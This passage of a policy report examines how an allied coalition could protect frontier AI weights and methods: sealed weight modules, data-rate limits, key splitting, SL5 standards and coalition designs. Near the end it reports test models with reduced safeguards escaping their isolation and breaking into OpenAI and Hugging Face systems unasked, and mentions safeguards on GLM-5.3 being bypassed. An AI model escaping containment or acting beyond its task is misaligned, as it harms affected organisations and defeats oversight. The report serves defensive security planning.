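Gekker and colleagues also propose a new device, the secure weight module, for developers worried about the most capable states. It would be sealed, and would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside. Banks already protect cryptographic keys with hardware security modules, which are smaller devices built on the same principle.

An ordinary AI server runs an operating system, drivers and other general-purpose software, and a flaw in any of them may help a thief. The module would run none of this software. Users could send requests and receive answers, but the circuits would include no command for reading out the weights. The weights would have their own section of memory, connected to the section for requests and answers only by fixed pathways. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the device would erase its secrets if someone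 tried to open it. Because the design would be much simpler than a normal AI chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some attacks cannot work.

Nobody can buy one yet, and its parts are at different stages:

| Part of the module | How close it is |
|---|---|
| Casing that resists state attackers | Leading firms estimate 18 months to four years of development |
| Chip that can only run a model | Still to be designed, and much harder than the simple chips in a bank's device |
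| Interface that does not gradually reveal the model | An open research problem |
| The complete module | Probably several years from production |

The interface may be the hardest part to secure, because even a perfectly sealed module has to give answers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving users less detail about how the model chose its words, adding small random errors, or watching for suspicious patterns of requests. These measures could all make the model less useful to honest customers, and none is a proven solution.

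Scher and Thiergart describe a possible stopgap that would attach a secure processor to an existing AI chip and enclose both in a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

A host state could still try to break into a sealed module in a laboratory, perhaps ruining several before it succeeded. But those attempts would leave modules broken or missing, which inspectors could discover by counting the modules and checking their seals. A host that was caught could be denied the next model.

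### Limiting how fast data can leave

Developers can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. In a strict version, the servers would have one cable to the outside world, and a simple device on it would let only a fixed amount of data leave each second. The model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so the limit would delay a thief much more than it would delay users.

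Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else, just enough for requests and answers. They proposed this design to keep the chips from joining a large training run elsewhere, but it would also slow the theft of weights. They think engineers could build it with minor changes to existing technology. Gekker and colleagues suggest also proving mathematically that the network equipment cannot send out more than the permitted amount.

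Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Copying them out of a site at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days. Limiting the rate to ten kilobytes a second would stretch that to about 6.3 years, by which time the weights would be worth very little. But a thief who had got into five sites holding the same weights could copy a different fifth from each and have everything in about 1.3 years. The thief could also store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 before sending the file, which would shrink it to half a terabyte but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

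| What the thief sends | At 1 megabyte a second per site | At 10 kilobytes a second per site |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights from one site | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Shrunken weights from one site | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| Full weights from five sites | 4.6 days | 1.3 years |
| Shrunken weights from five sites | 1.2 days | 3.8 months |

At the slower rate, a whole site could produce only about 2,500 tokens a second, since English text takes up about four bytes per token. That would serve around 50 people at once if each received 50 tokens a second, which might be enough for a weapons laboratory but not for a national health service. One megabyte a second would serve about 5,000 people at once, but the host could copy out the weights in less than a month.

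A coalition could set one total limit for all sites, so that adding a site wouldn't weaken it. For two terabytes to take at least a year to copy, the total would have to stay below about 63 kilobytes a second. Split evenly among five sites, that would be less than 13 kilobytes a second each. Existing members would have to give up some capacity whenever a new one joined.

The device counts bytes without interpreting them, so it works even if a thief disguises the weights as ordinary answers. But it would not stop a host that ran a second cable into the room or carried the disks out. Encryption would make the disks useless without the key, so there is good reason to combine the two measures. Someone the developer trusts would still have to check for extra cables.

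### Splitting the key among members

Encrypting the weights creates a smaller secret to protect, the key. If five allies each had the whole key and a copy of the encrypted file, a thief could get the weights by robbing just one of them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares so that, for example, any three of five people can rebuild it but two together learn nothing about it.

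The method relies on the fact that three points are enough to fix a parabola, a simple curve, while two are not. Suppose the secret is 7. The person splitting it picks a random parabola that has a height of 7 at x = 0, such as

y = 7 + 2x + x²

The five members receive the heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and any other three can use a similar formula. Two members can't recover it, because a parabola through their two points could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

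If each share has a 5% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three or more of the five is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If five members each hold a full copy with the same 5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 22.6%, using the earlier calculation. The coalition can choose a different threshold, but a higher one makes it easier for members to block use of the model, on purpose or by accident. The last column below assumes that each member is unreachable 10% of the time.

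| Shares needed | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough | Who can block use | Chance that too few members are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | Only all five together | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | Any four | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | Any three | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | Any two | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | Any one | 41% |

Three of five looks like a sensible compromise, but the risk could easily be higher than 0.12%. If all the members kept their shares with one cloud company that had a 3% yearly risk of exposing everything, the total risk would rise to about 3.1%. Thieves can also collect shares over several years. After three years, the chance that any given share had been stolen would be about 14%, and the chance that a thief had at least three would be 2.3%. Members can reduce this to about 0.35% by replacing their shares every year with new ones for the same key,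 because old shares can't be combined with new ones.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips then need all of them unencrypted. Suppose one data centre runs the model and has a 5% yearly risk of theft. With the key split among five members, the total risk is about 5.1%, almost all of it from the data centre. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted or divided, but they are far too slow to be practical for a frontier model. Key splitting is therefore most useful for backups, copies in transit and emergency copies that nobody is using.

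### Can a shared key give allies a veto?

A coalition could also share control of a jointly owned model by splitting the key needed to start it. If starting the model required key shares from three of five governments, allies would have some power over it without storing a copy that thieves could take.

That power would be limited once the model was running, because the servers would already have the key. For a later refusal to take effect, the protected software would have to erase the key regularly, perhaps every week, and request it again. This would work only if the host could not extract the weights in the meantime.

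The United States might be the country most able to extract the weights. Forethought's plan for an international project would put half of the computing there, and an American agency with physical access to the servers would have the same opportunities to copy the weights as any other host. The developer's engineers might also have kept an unencrypted copy from training. To rule that out, the project would have to train the model inside protected hardware from the beginning, but Gekker and colleagues say that current work on confidential computing focuses mainly on running finished models.

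Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding member a switch to shut down the project's data centres. A longer version of the proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, concedes that the United States might not accept this and offers a milder alternative in which each member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies destroyed theirs, the project could no longer train its largest models, but the chips left in America could easily run an existing one.

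Political objections may matter more than technical ones. If the United States insists on keeping the final decision, as Belfield expects, it will not accept a key that three allies could withhold. It would more readily accept a two-part key. The United States would hold one part, and four allies would split the other so that any three could rebuild it. Opening the weights would then require the consent of both the United States and three allies. This would avoid the conflict between voting rights and key shares in Forethought's plan.

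A government that holds part of a key can stop a model from running, but it can't make another government supply the missing part. Such a veto would not have helped allies in June 2026, when Washington cut off access to models they wanted to keep using. To protect themselves against a cut-off, allies would need an escrowed copy of the weights and enough key shares to open it without the United States, and Washington would have little reason to agree to that.

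Allies have a better chance of getting a veto over new copies. The coalition could leave daily use to the owner but require three of five members to release the key before another site could decrypt the weights. Every member would have a reason to support this rule because each new site raises the risk of theft for all of them. A government that kept a secret unencrypted copy could still break the rule, but no member could openly send the model to a favoured partner with poor security unless at least two others agreed.

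## How can algorithms and research be shared, and what does need-to-know cost?

Limiting the rate of outgoing data does little to protect ideas. At ten kilobytes a second, a page describing a new training method would leave a data centre in less than a second, and a training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code, about two megabytes, would take under four minutes. Splitting a key among allies doesn't help much either, because researchers have to read a method and argue about it before they can use it.

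Researchers also remember methods when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists gossip and job moves among the ways methods spread between companies. Releasing a product also gives away part of the secret, because it shows other researchers that the method works, and they may then try harder to reconstruct it from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Within months, several other developers had reasoning models, some of which took several times less computing power to train.

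### The 2024 case for guarding algorithms first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies needed to secure their methods years before their weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China. But he believed that American researchers were already working out the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence, and that a spy could learn them at a San Francisco party.

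Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. Leading developers had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected them to pull years ahead unless the secrets leaked. By his estimate, getting those secrets could then be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. At threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold one about four. He expected some further gains, but his estimate still depends on a long lead.

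He thought companies could keep such secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but probably only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, whose staff generally don't leak secrets even though an hour's conversation could give away the firm's whole advantage. That comparison may be too hopeful, because trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, while California, where most leading American AI developers are headquartered, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

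The lead of several years has not appeared. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because companies never protected their methods as he advised, and their secrets leaked. But a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation even if the company that built it keeps its training methods completely secret.

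Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A company that learns a rival's method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the rival advances in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would be odd if they could learn everything they needed by copying. Distillation probably helps them more than copying methods does. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it can reduce the computing power needed severalfold.

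### How long does a secret keep its value?

Researchers can measure how long a closed model's abilities stay exclusive, even though nobody can directly observe how long a method stays secret. They take the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and check the age of the closed model it matches.

Epoch AI measures how far behind open models are with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues compared models on coding, web research and similar tasks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7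 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

| Source | Abilities compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding and other work by AI agents | About 5 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
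| UK AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models of early and mid-2025 |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Developers can train their models for a public test, so the private tests may be more accurate. If better algorithms still halve the computing power needed every eight months, as they did until 2023, a rival whose methods are four months out of date needs about 1.4 times as much, and one ten months behind needs about 2.4 times as much. These advantages are useful but far smaller than tenfold.

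The lag is only a rough measure of how long a secret lasts, because it runs from one release to the next, and a developer may have used its method long before releasing anything. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A rival may also match a model without learning how its developer built it. Still, Cloutier and colleagues conclude that "nothing stays secret forever", and they found that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era of AI.

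#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

An average lag can hide a much larger gap in the most dangerous skills. On Cloutier and colleagues' general tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. But it did far worse in a joint British and American study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026).

Kimi K3 never used any of the 41 browser flaws to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so with an average of 20. In the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

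These were preliminary tests on a small set of tasks, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The public versions of the American models, with their safeguards on, would also have been less useful to an attacker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the closed models refused to write attack code, because a model trained on their outputs would then see few examples of it.

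The gap soon narrowed. By September another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but other testers also found the model capable. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

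A lead this short weakens the case for keeping methods from allies. If rivals will work out a training method within six months, hiding it from a British or Dutch partner protects it for six months at most, and the partner's researchers cannot improve it during that time. The lead can still be valuable if the coalition uses it well. UK AISI describes the gap in cyber skills as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download similar abilities.

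#### If AI speeds up AI research

A short lead matters more when progress is faster. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that the research help companies got from their own models was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. Companies with the most chips could then run the most automated researchers and pull further ahead.

The figures below show how much more computing power a rival would need if its methods were behind by a given length of time. They assume that better algorithms now halve the required computing power every eight months and that AI could speed this up.

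| Rival's delay | Today's pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6.2 times | About 430 times |

Progress might hit limits well before it reaches the largest of these figures. But at ten times today's pace, a developer that leaked one month's work would lose as much of its lead as it would now by leaking ten months' work. Weights would become more valuable too. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal a model capable of AI research and use it to make the next discoveries itself, even if it had been far behind. A coalition that shares its methods freely today should therefore decide in advance what rate of progress would make it stop sharing.

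### What need-to-know costs

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much compartments slow down an AI company. Aschenbrenner used a 10% slowdown as an example. No company would want to accept that while its competitors didn't, but he argued that the country would be better off if they all accepted it, because losing 10% of the progress is better than having all the secrets stolen.

The choice is harder when secrecy would only delay a rival. Suppose secrecy increases the rival's delay from four months to seven and slows the leader by 10%. If the rival only copies, the leader gains three months and keeps them. If the rival makes its own discoveries at the leader's original pace, the leader loses 1.2 months of its lead every year, which erases the gain after two and a half years.

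Delays to experiments would probably cause much of the slowdown. AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI, and the result of one often determines what researchers try next. If each experiment takes four days and approval adds a fifth, a researcher who runs them one after the other completes 20% fewer in a year. Running several at once would reduce the loss. Compartments can also waste experiments, because a team that can't see another team's failures may repeat them.

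Need-to-know rules would also leave fewer people able to notice mistakes. If each reader has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, ten independent readers will find it 89% of the time, and three will find it only 49% of the time. The best evidence for this effect is a handful of cases. At Oak Ridge, the Army's secrecy left workers handling uranium dangerously until scientists from Los Alamos intervened. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after Anthropic and the British institute had tested them. The Amazon researchers needed only to use the model, though, so a developer can get some outside checking without revealing how it trained the model.

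The June order also showed how nationality rules can disrupt a research team. It kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, and nobody has published an estimate of how much work was lost. A joint laboratory with staff from five countries would lose most of its team under a similar order.

Permanent rules of this kind could also help China. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Refusing to hire them would keep out some spies but would also push many honest researchers towards Chinese developers.

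Safety research may suffer more than other research. Much of it involves testing the newest model to see how it misbehaves, which is difficult if only a few people may use that model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings also need to record large amounts of data from inside it, and security staff may block this because the records could reveal the weights. Open-weight models soften these expected effects, and a UK AISI team uses such models for some of its research. When open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, outsiders can study fairly recent systems, but they may still miss a danger that first appears in the newest closed model.

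### Which research can allies share?

Even rivals can do some safety research together. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this precedent and ask four questions about any joint project:

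- Would it advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere?
- Would it help the rival catch up?
- Would it expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

They conclude that verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system or data centre) and shared protocols are easier to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rule out working together on the harder areas. Their ratings are judgements about kinds of research, because there is no record of leaks to measure. The last column of the table applies their questions to allies.

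| Research | Main risks with a rival | With an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses; a hidden back door lets someone cheat | Share the designs and let outsiders look for flaws; limit what inspectors record at each site |
| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident reports | Countries push for rules that favour their own companies | Share widely, but leave out details of security that still has holes |
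| Infrastructure, such as testing software and shared chips | Someone misuses the chips or tampers with the software | Share testing software; control who can run large jobs on the chips |
| Evaluations | Tests reveal national secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Share most results; keep dangerous methods among vetted testers |

Sharing research with allies is often meant to help them catch up, so the coalition should ask what a hostile state would gain if a partner leaked the work. An allied government is unlikely to plant a back door deliberately, but a spy on its staff might, so shared code still needs to be checked.

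Evaluations need the most care because the methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and so find out the worst it can do, can also be used to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. An instruction that short would be almost impossible to keep secret once every partner's testers knew it. The testers could instead tell other members how dangerous a model is without explaining how they got it to perform so well.

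Allies have a particular reason to cooperate on protecting weights, since one member's weak security can harm them all. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for the equipment that stores weights and ways for outsiders to check a site's security without accessing the weights. Members could publish these designs and pay people to find faults in them, while keeping the details of their own sites private.

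Training methods are harder to share, because they directly help whoever steals them. A coalition could release each method to partners after a set period, perhaps six months from when the developer first uses it, or earlier if a rival publishes the same idea. The developer might object that companies in allied countries are its competitors too. The coalition could pay the developer for early release, or require those companies to share their own methods in return.

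## Can a coalition be both cohesive and secure against a hostile state?

An ally that gets too little from a coalition will leave, and one that gets too much may cost the others more in stolen secrets than it contributes. A lasting coalition therefore has to satisfy two conditions for each member:

- **Staying:** V − c > W. The member's access is worth V a year, and its contribution costs c. What remains must exceed W, the value of its best alternative outside the coalition.
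- **Security:** c > r × L. The contribution must exceed the expected loss from theft, which is the extra yearly risk r that the member brings, multiplied by the loss L if a hostile state gets the model.

The value of r can be smaller than the risk of theft at the ally's own site, because an excluded ally might train a comparable model and have it stolen.

### One ally and three kinds of access

Suppose an ally offers $3 billion a year, and the theft of the coalition's best model would cost the other members $60 billion. The ally could get $2 billion of value a year on its own from downloadable models. These figures are invented because nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

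| Access | Yearly value to the ally | What the ally keeps after paying $3 billion | Extra yearly risk of theft | Expected loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | $4 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% | $0.3 billion |
| Copy run by the owner's staff | $6 billion | $3 billion | 3% | $1.8 billion |
| Copy kept by a licensed host | $7 billion | $4 billion | 10% | $6 billion |

With hosted access, the ally keeps only $1 billion and would be better off leaving. A licensed copy would satisfy the ally but cost the others twice what it pays. Only the copy run by the owner's staff meets both conditions.

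A negotiable contribution leaves more room for agreement. The ally would accept hosted access for any payment below $2 billion, and the others would accept any payment above $0.3 billion. Some payment will suit both sides whenever V − r × L is greater than W. The value of V − r × L is $3.7 billion for hosted access, $4.2 billion for the copy run by the owner's staff and $1 billion for the licensed copy. If the ally had an alternative worth $4.5 billion, perhaps a place in another group's project, no payment would make any of the three acceptable to both sides.

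Contributions in kind can help, because a chipmaking part may be worth far more to the coalition than it costs the ally to supply. Fear of a cut-off reduces what the ally would pay. If the ally sees a 25% chance each year that the owner's government will withdraw its hosted access for the whole year, that access is worth only $3 billion, and the most the ally would pay falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. At a 50% chance, it would pay nothing.

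The loss from a theft matters most. With the alternative back at $2 billion, the licensed copy can work only while a theft would cost less than $50 billion. The limit is about $133 billion for the copy run by the owner's staff and $400 billion for hosted access. More capable models would also be worth more to the ally, which would raise these limits. But if the danger grows faster than the benefit, the coalition will have to take copies back from allies that have come to rely on them.

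### How far are companies from stopping a state?

An ally's security matters less if a hostile state can steal the model from its owner. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. That level of security is enough to stop most criminals but not leading state services. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same report, puts both companies below SL3.

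Anonymous sources are weak support for a rating this precise, but an essay from earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also put frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but through its network rather than the special hardware that SL4 requires. In March the company accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured publishing system and, later that month, the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3, so the leading developers have probably improved, though not enough to keep out a capable state.

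The essay recommends starting with models that companies use internally, because these may be the most capable and often lack safeguards. If a coalition's testers use models without safeguards, the coalition should protect those models more strictly than the versions sold to the public.

Governments could speed up the work. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer frontier developers and their data centres the voluntary threat-detection help it already gives some other companies. They also propose a small pilot of highly secure servers for running models, to find out whether the strictest protections are practical and what they cost. Allies would need this information before deciding whether to build a secure site of their own.

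### What the SL5 draft would mean for allies

The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in spring 2026. It starts with the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, the weights stay in "enclaves", groups of machines that run only tested and approved software. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing data keeps anyone from sending the weights out over a cable. Staff use encrypted disks for larger transfers. A wider network surrounds the enclaves, with no connection to the outside world, and researchers can run experiments there without direct access to the weights.

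Rooms connected to this network have shielding against stray radio signals, which can reveal what a computer is processing. At least two people with the highest level of approval must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else.

The authors doubt that private companies can vet those people well enough. Companies may need classified contracts, information from intelligence agencies or new legal powers. In a coalition, several governments would have to help, because American agencies know much less about a Dutch engineer than Dutch agencies do. The Americans relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs for the same reason, and it failed to identify him as a Soviet spy.

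Current chips also don't protect model weights well enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private. Buyers need to ask for better protection during a chip's design, years before they can use the chip. Several governments ordering together would have more influence over chipmakers than one developer would.

SL5 may come too late for the models that need it most. The SL5 draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force behind the draft, thinks that without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

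Automated research would also make ordinary hosted access less attractive. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, developers would increasingly get more value from using their best models for research than from selling access to them. An ally that could only buy the public version would miss much of that value. If a model were kept inside a sealed network, the ally also could not reach it over the internet.

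The draft allows remote offices on the sealed network if they meet all its requirements. An allied government could therefore have a guarded office in London or Tokyo, where its researchers used the newest model over an encrypted link while the weights stayed in the United States. This would be a stricter form of hosted access. However, the authors are not sure that even several layers of encryption equipment can protect long-distance links between enclaves from the most capable states. An office link would carry much less data, but it would face the same attackers.

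### Does AI help thieves or defenders more?

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its hardest test yet of whether AI models can break into a network. The simulated network, Zero Energy, belonged to an imaginary company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, although the testers had not planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April the best result on any AISI network had been against a small, weakly defended one.

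The models had to take control of the Windows computers in the company's research division by recovering an administrator's scrambled password. They received only that goal, worked out the steps themselves, and built some of their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outer servers.

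An earlier outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reassuring. It found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on tasks that involved avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Stealth matters a great deal for stealing weights, because a thief with an administrator's password still has to move terabytes of data without anyone stopping the transfer.

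The price per run may be the most important result for a coalition. The simple formula for combined theft risk overstates the danger of extra partners if a state can carry out only a few serious operations a year. But the $10 million budget of one SL4-type operation would pay for almost 60,000 runs at $168 each. Real attacks would cost more and might alert defenders, but a state could try every member and many of their suppliers instead of choosing one target, which would make the number of partners matter more.

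AI models can also break out of the systems meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during the company's security tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A coalition that lets several governments test unrestricted models would need strong isolation at every site, even if all the testers were loyal.

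Defenders can use AI too. According to OpenAI, it can help them find and fix flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks on a scale that was impossible before. It might also help programmers write computer-checkable mathematical proofs that software has particular security properties.

Coalition members can share such proofs more safely than almost anything else they make, because each member can check a proof on its own computer without trusting whoever wrote it, and a leak does no harm. The proofs would also suit the SL5 enclaves, which contain as little software as possible. But a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. A program proven to have no memory errors could still give the wrong person access.

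OpenAI says defenders have a brief window in which AI can give them an advantage. This seems plausible for software, since the owners of the best models can look for flaws before rivals have equally good tools. The claim is less plausible for bribery, blackmail or a host government that seizes a building. If software becomes harder to break, states will probably put more effort into recruiting insiders, and each new coalition member gives them more people to approach.

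### Four designs

The four designs below make different trade-offs between control and security. Belfield proposes an allied project with its computers in the United States, where American agencies would protect them. Forethought would spread an international project's data centres across its founding members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers without the United States or China. In the fourth design, countries keep their projects national and offer allies only hosted access.

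| Design | Where the weights would be | Why allies would stay | Biggest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied project | In the United States, and possibly with licensed hosts in member countries | Access, profits and consultation | Washington could change the terms |
| Forethought's international project | Half of the computing in the United States, the rest in other founding countries | Votes on major decisions, shares and shutdown switches | Several sites and host governments to watch |
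| The partnership proposed by Abecassis and colleagues | At a few core sites, with some training shared across borders | Guaranteed access that neither superpower controls | Fewer chips, and training that is hard to secure |
| National project with hosted access | On the owner's machines | Useful models at a low price | The owner or its government could end access |

#### Belfield's allied project

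If the project ran the model only on American machines, an ally that joined would add people who knew the project's secrets but no copies of the weights. Belfield's other option, licensed hosts in member countries, would add copies. Belfield considers an allied project less secure than a national one, because a national project can apply the strictest rules, but more secure than a private one. The comparison with private projects fits the evidence that private companies are still only around SL3.

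Belfield also considers spreading the computers across several countries, but says this would cost more, make the project harder to protect and make it harder to show rivals that nobody was training a model in secret. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

The staying condition is harder to meet, because an ally that dislikes an American decision can complain or leave but cannot take its share of an American data centre with it. Belfield's timetable would help, because the project would begin with a pilot and build each larger cluster only if the previous stage had gone well. An ally could therefore reconsider before paying for the next cluster.

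Later the project would absorb its remaining competitors, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the project. Thieves would then have fewer targets. Allies might stay in the coalition even if the United States treated them badly, because they would have fewer alternatives.

#### Forethought's international project

Allies would have more control in this design. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone with its majority of votes. But it would need at least five of the eight other founders to agree before deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its basic goals.

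The features that protect allies from Washington would make the project harder to secure. If several countries ran the newest model, a hostile state could try to steal it from any of them, and splitting the key among members would not protect the running copies. A hostile state that failed to steal a model might also try to use the shutdown switches to turn it off.

Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder, and would give every country with more than 1% of the investment a seat on the board. If China invested that much, it could take part in discussions about the weights the coalition is trying to protect from it. China would receive no part of the key, and it might have less reason to steal a model whose benefits it shared. But the board would need a separate group of cleared members for security matters.

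The project could keep the voting rules and give up most of the distributed computing. One site would train and run the newest model, while data centres in other member countries ran older models that were less valuable to steal.

#### A partnership of mid-sized powers

This design offers the best guarantee to countries worried that the United States might cut off their access, because the members would own the model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries risk losing access if they depend on foreign models and falling behind if they avoid them.

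Their figures also show how far behind the partnership would start. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of about 79,000. They argue that the partnership could still reach the frontier by pooling chips and researchers and concentrating on promising methods that need less computing power. They project that by 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. Several rich countries could afford that, though private American companies can spend more.

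The partnership would still need American chips, so Washington would keep some power over it. But a members' project could run for years on chips it had already bought, whereas hosted access can end within hours.

The blueprint says little about theft. It suggests using data centres in several countries for some of the training, which would conflict with the SL5 draft. Chips training a large model usually exchange updates every few seconds, but the draft would allow large transfers between enclaves only on physical disks. As one speculative option, the draft suggests exchanging updates once a day, which would allow only 100 exchanges in a 100-day run. It says training spread across sites may prove infeasible under its rules.

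While the partnership's models were no better than the best downloadable ones, they would hardly be worth stealing, so members could share them more freely. If the models caught up with the frontier, members would need much stricter rules, and it would be difficult to take copies back from governments that had paid for them.

#### National projects with hosted access

This design adds the least risk of weight theft, and an ally can join without paying for a data centre or changing its laws. It can meet both conditions when the ally contributes little, as in the earlier example. It is less suitable for an ally that supplies something essential and expects a say in return. If developers start keeping their best models for internal research, even a reliable hosted service might not be enough.

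### The case that the two aims conflict

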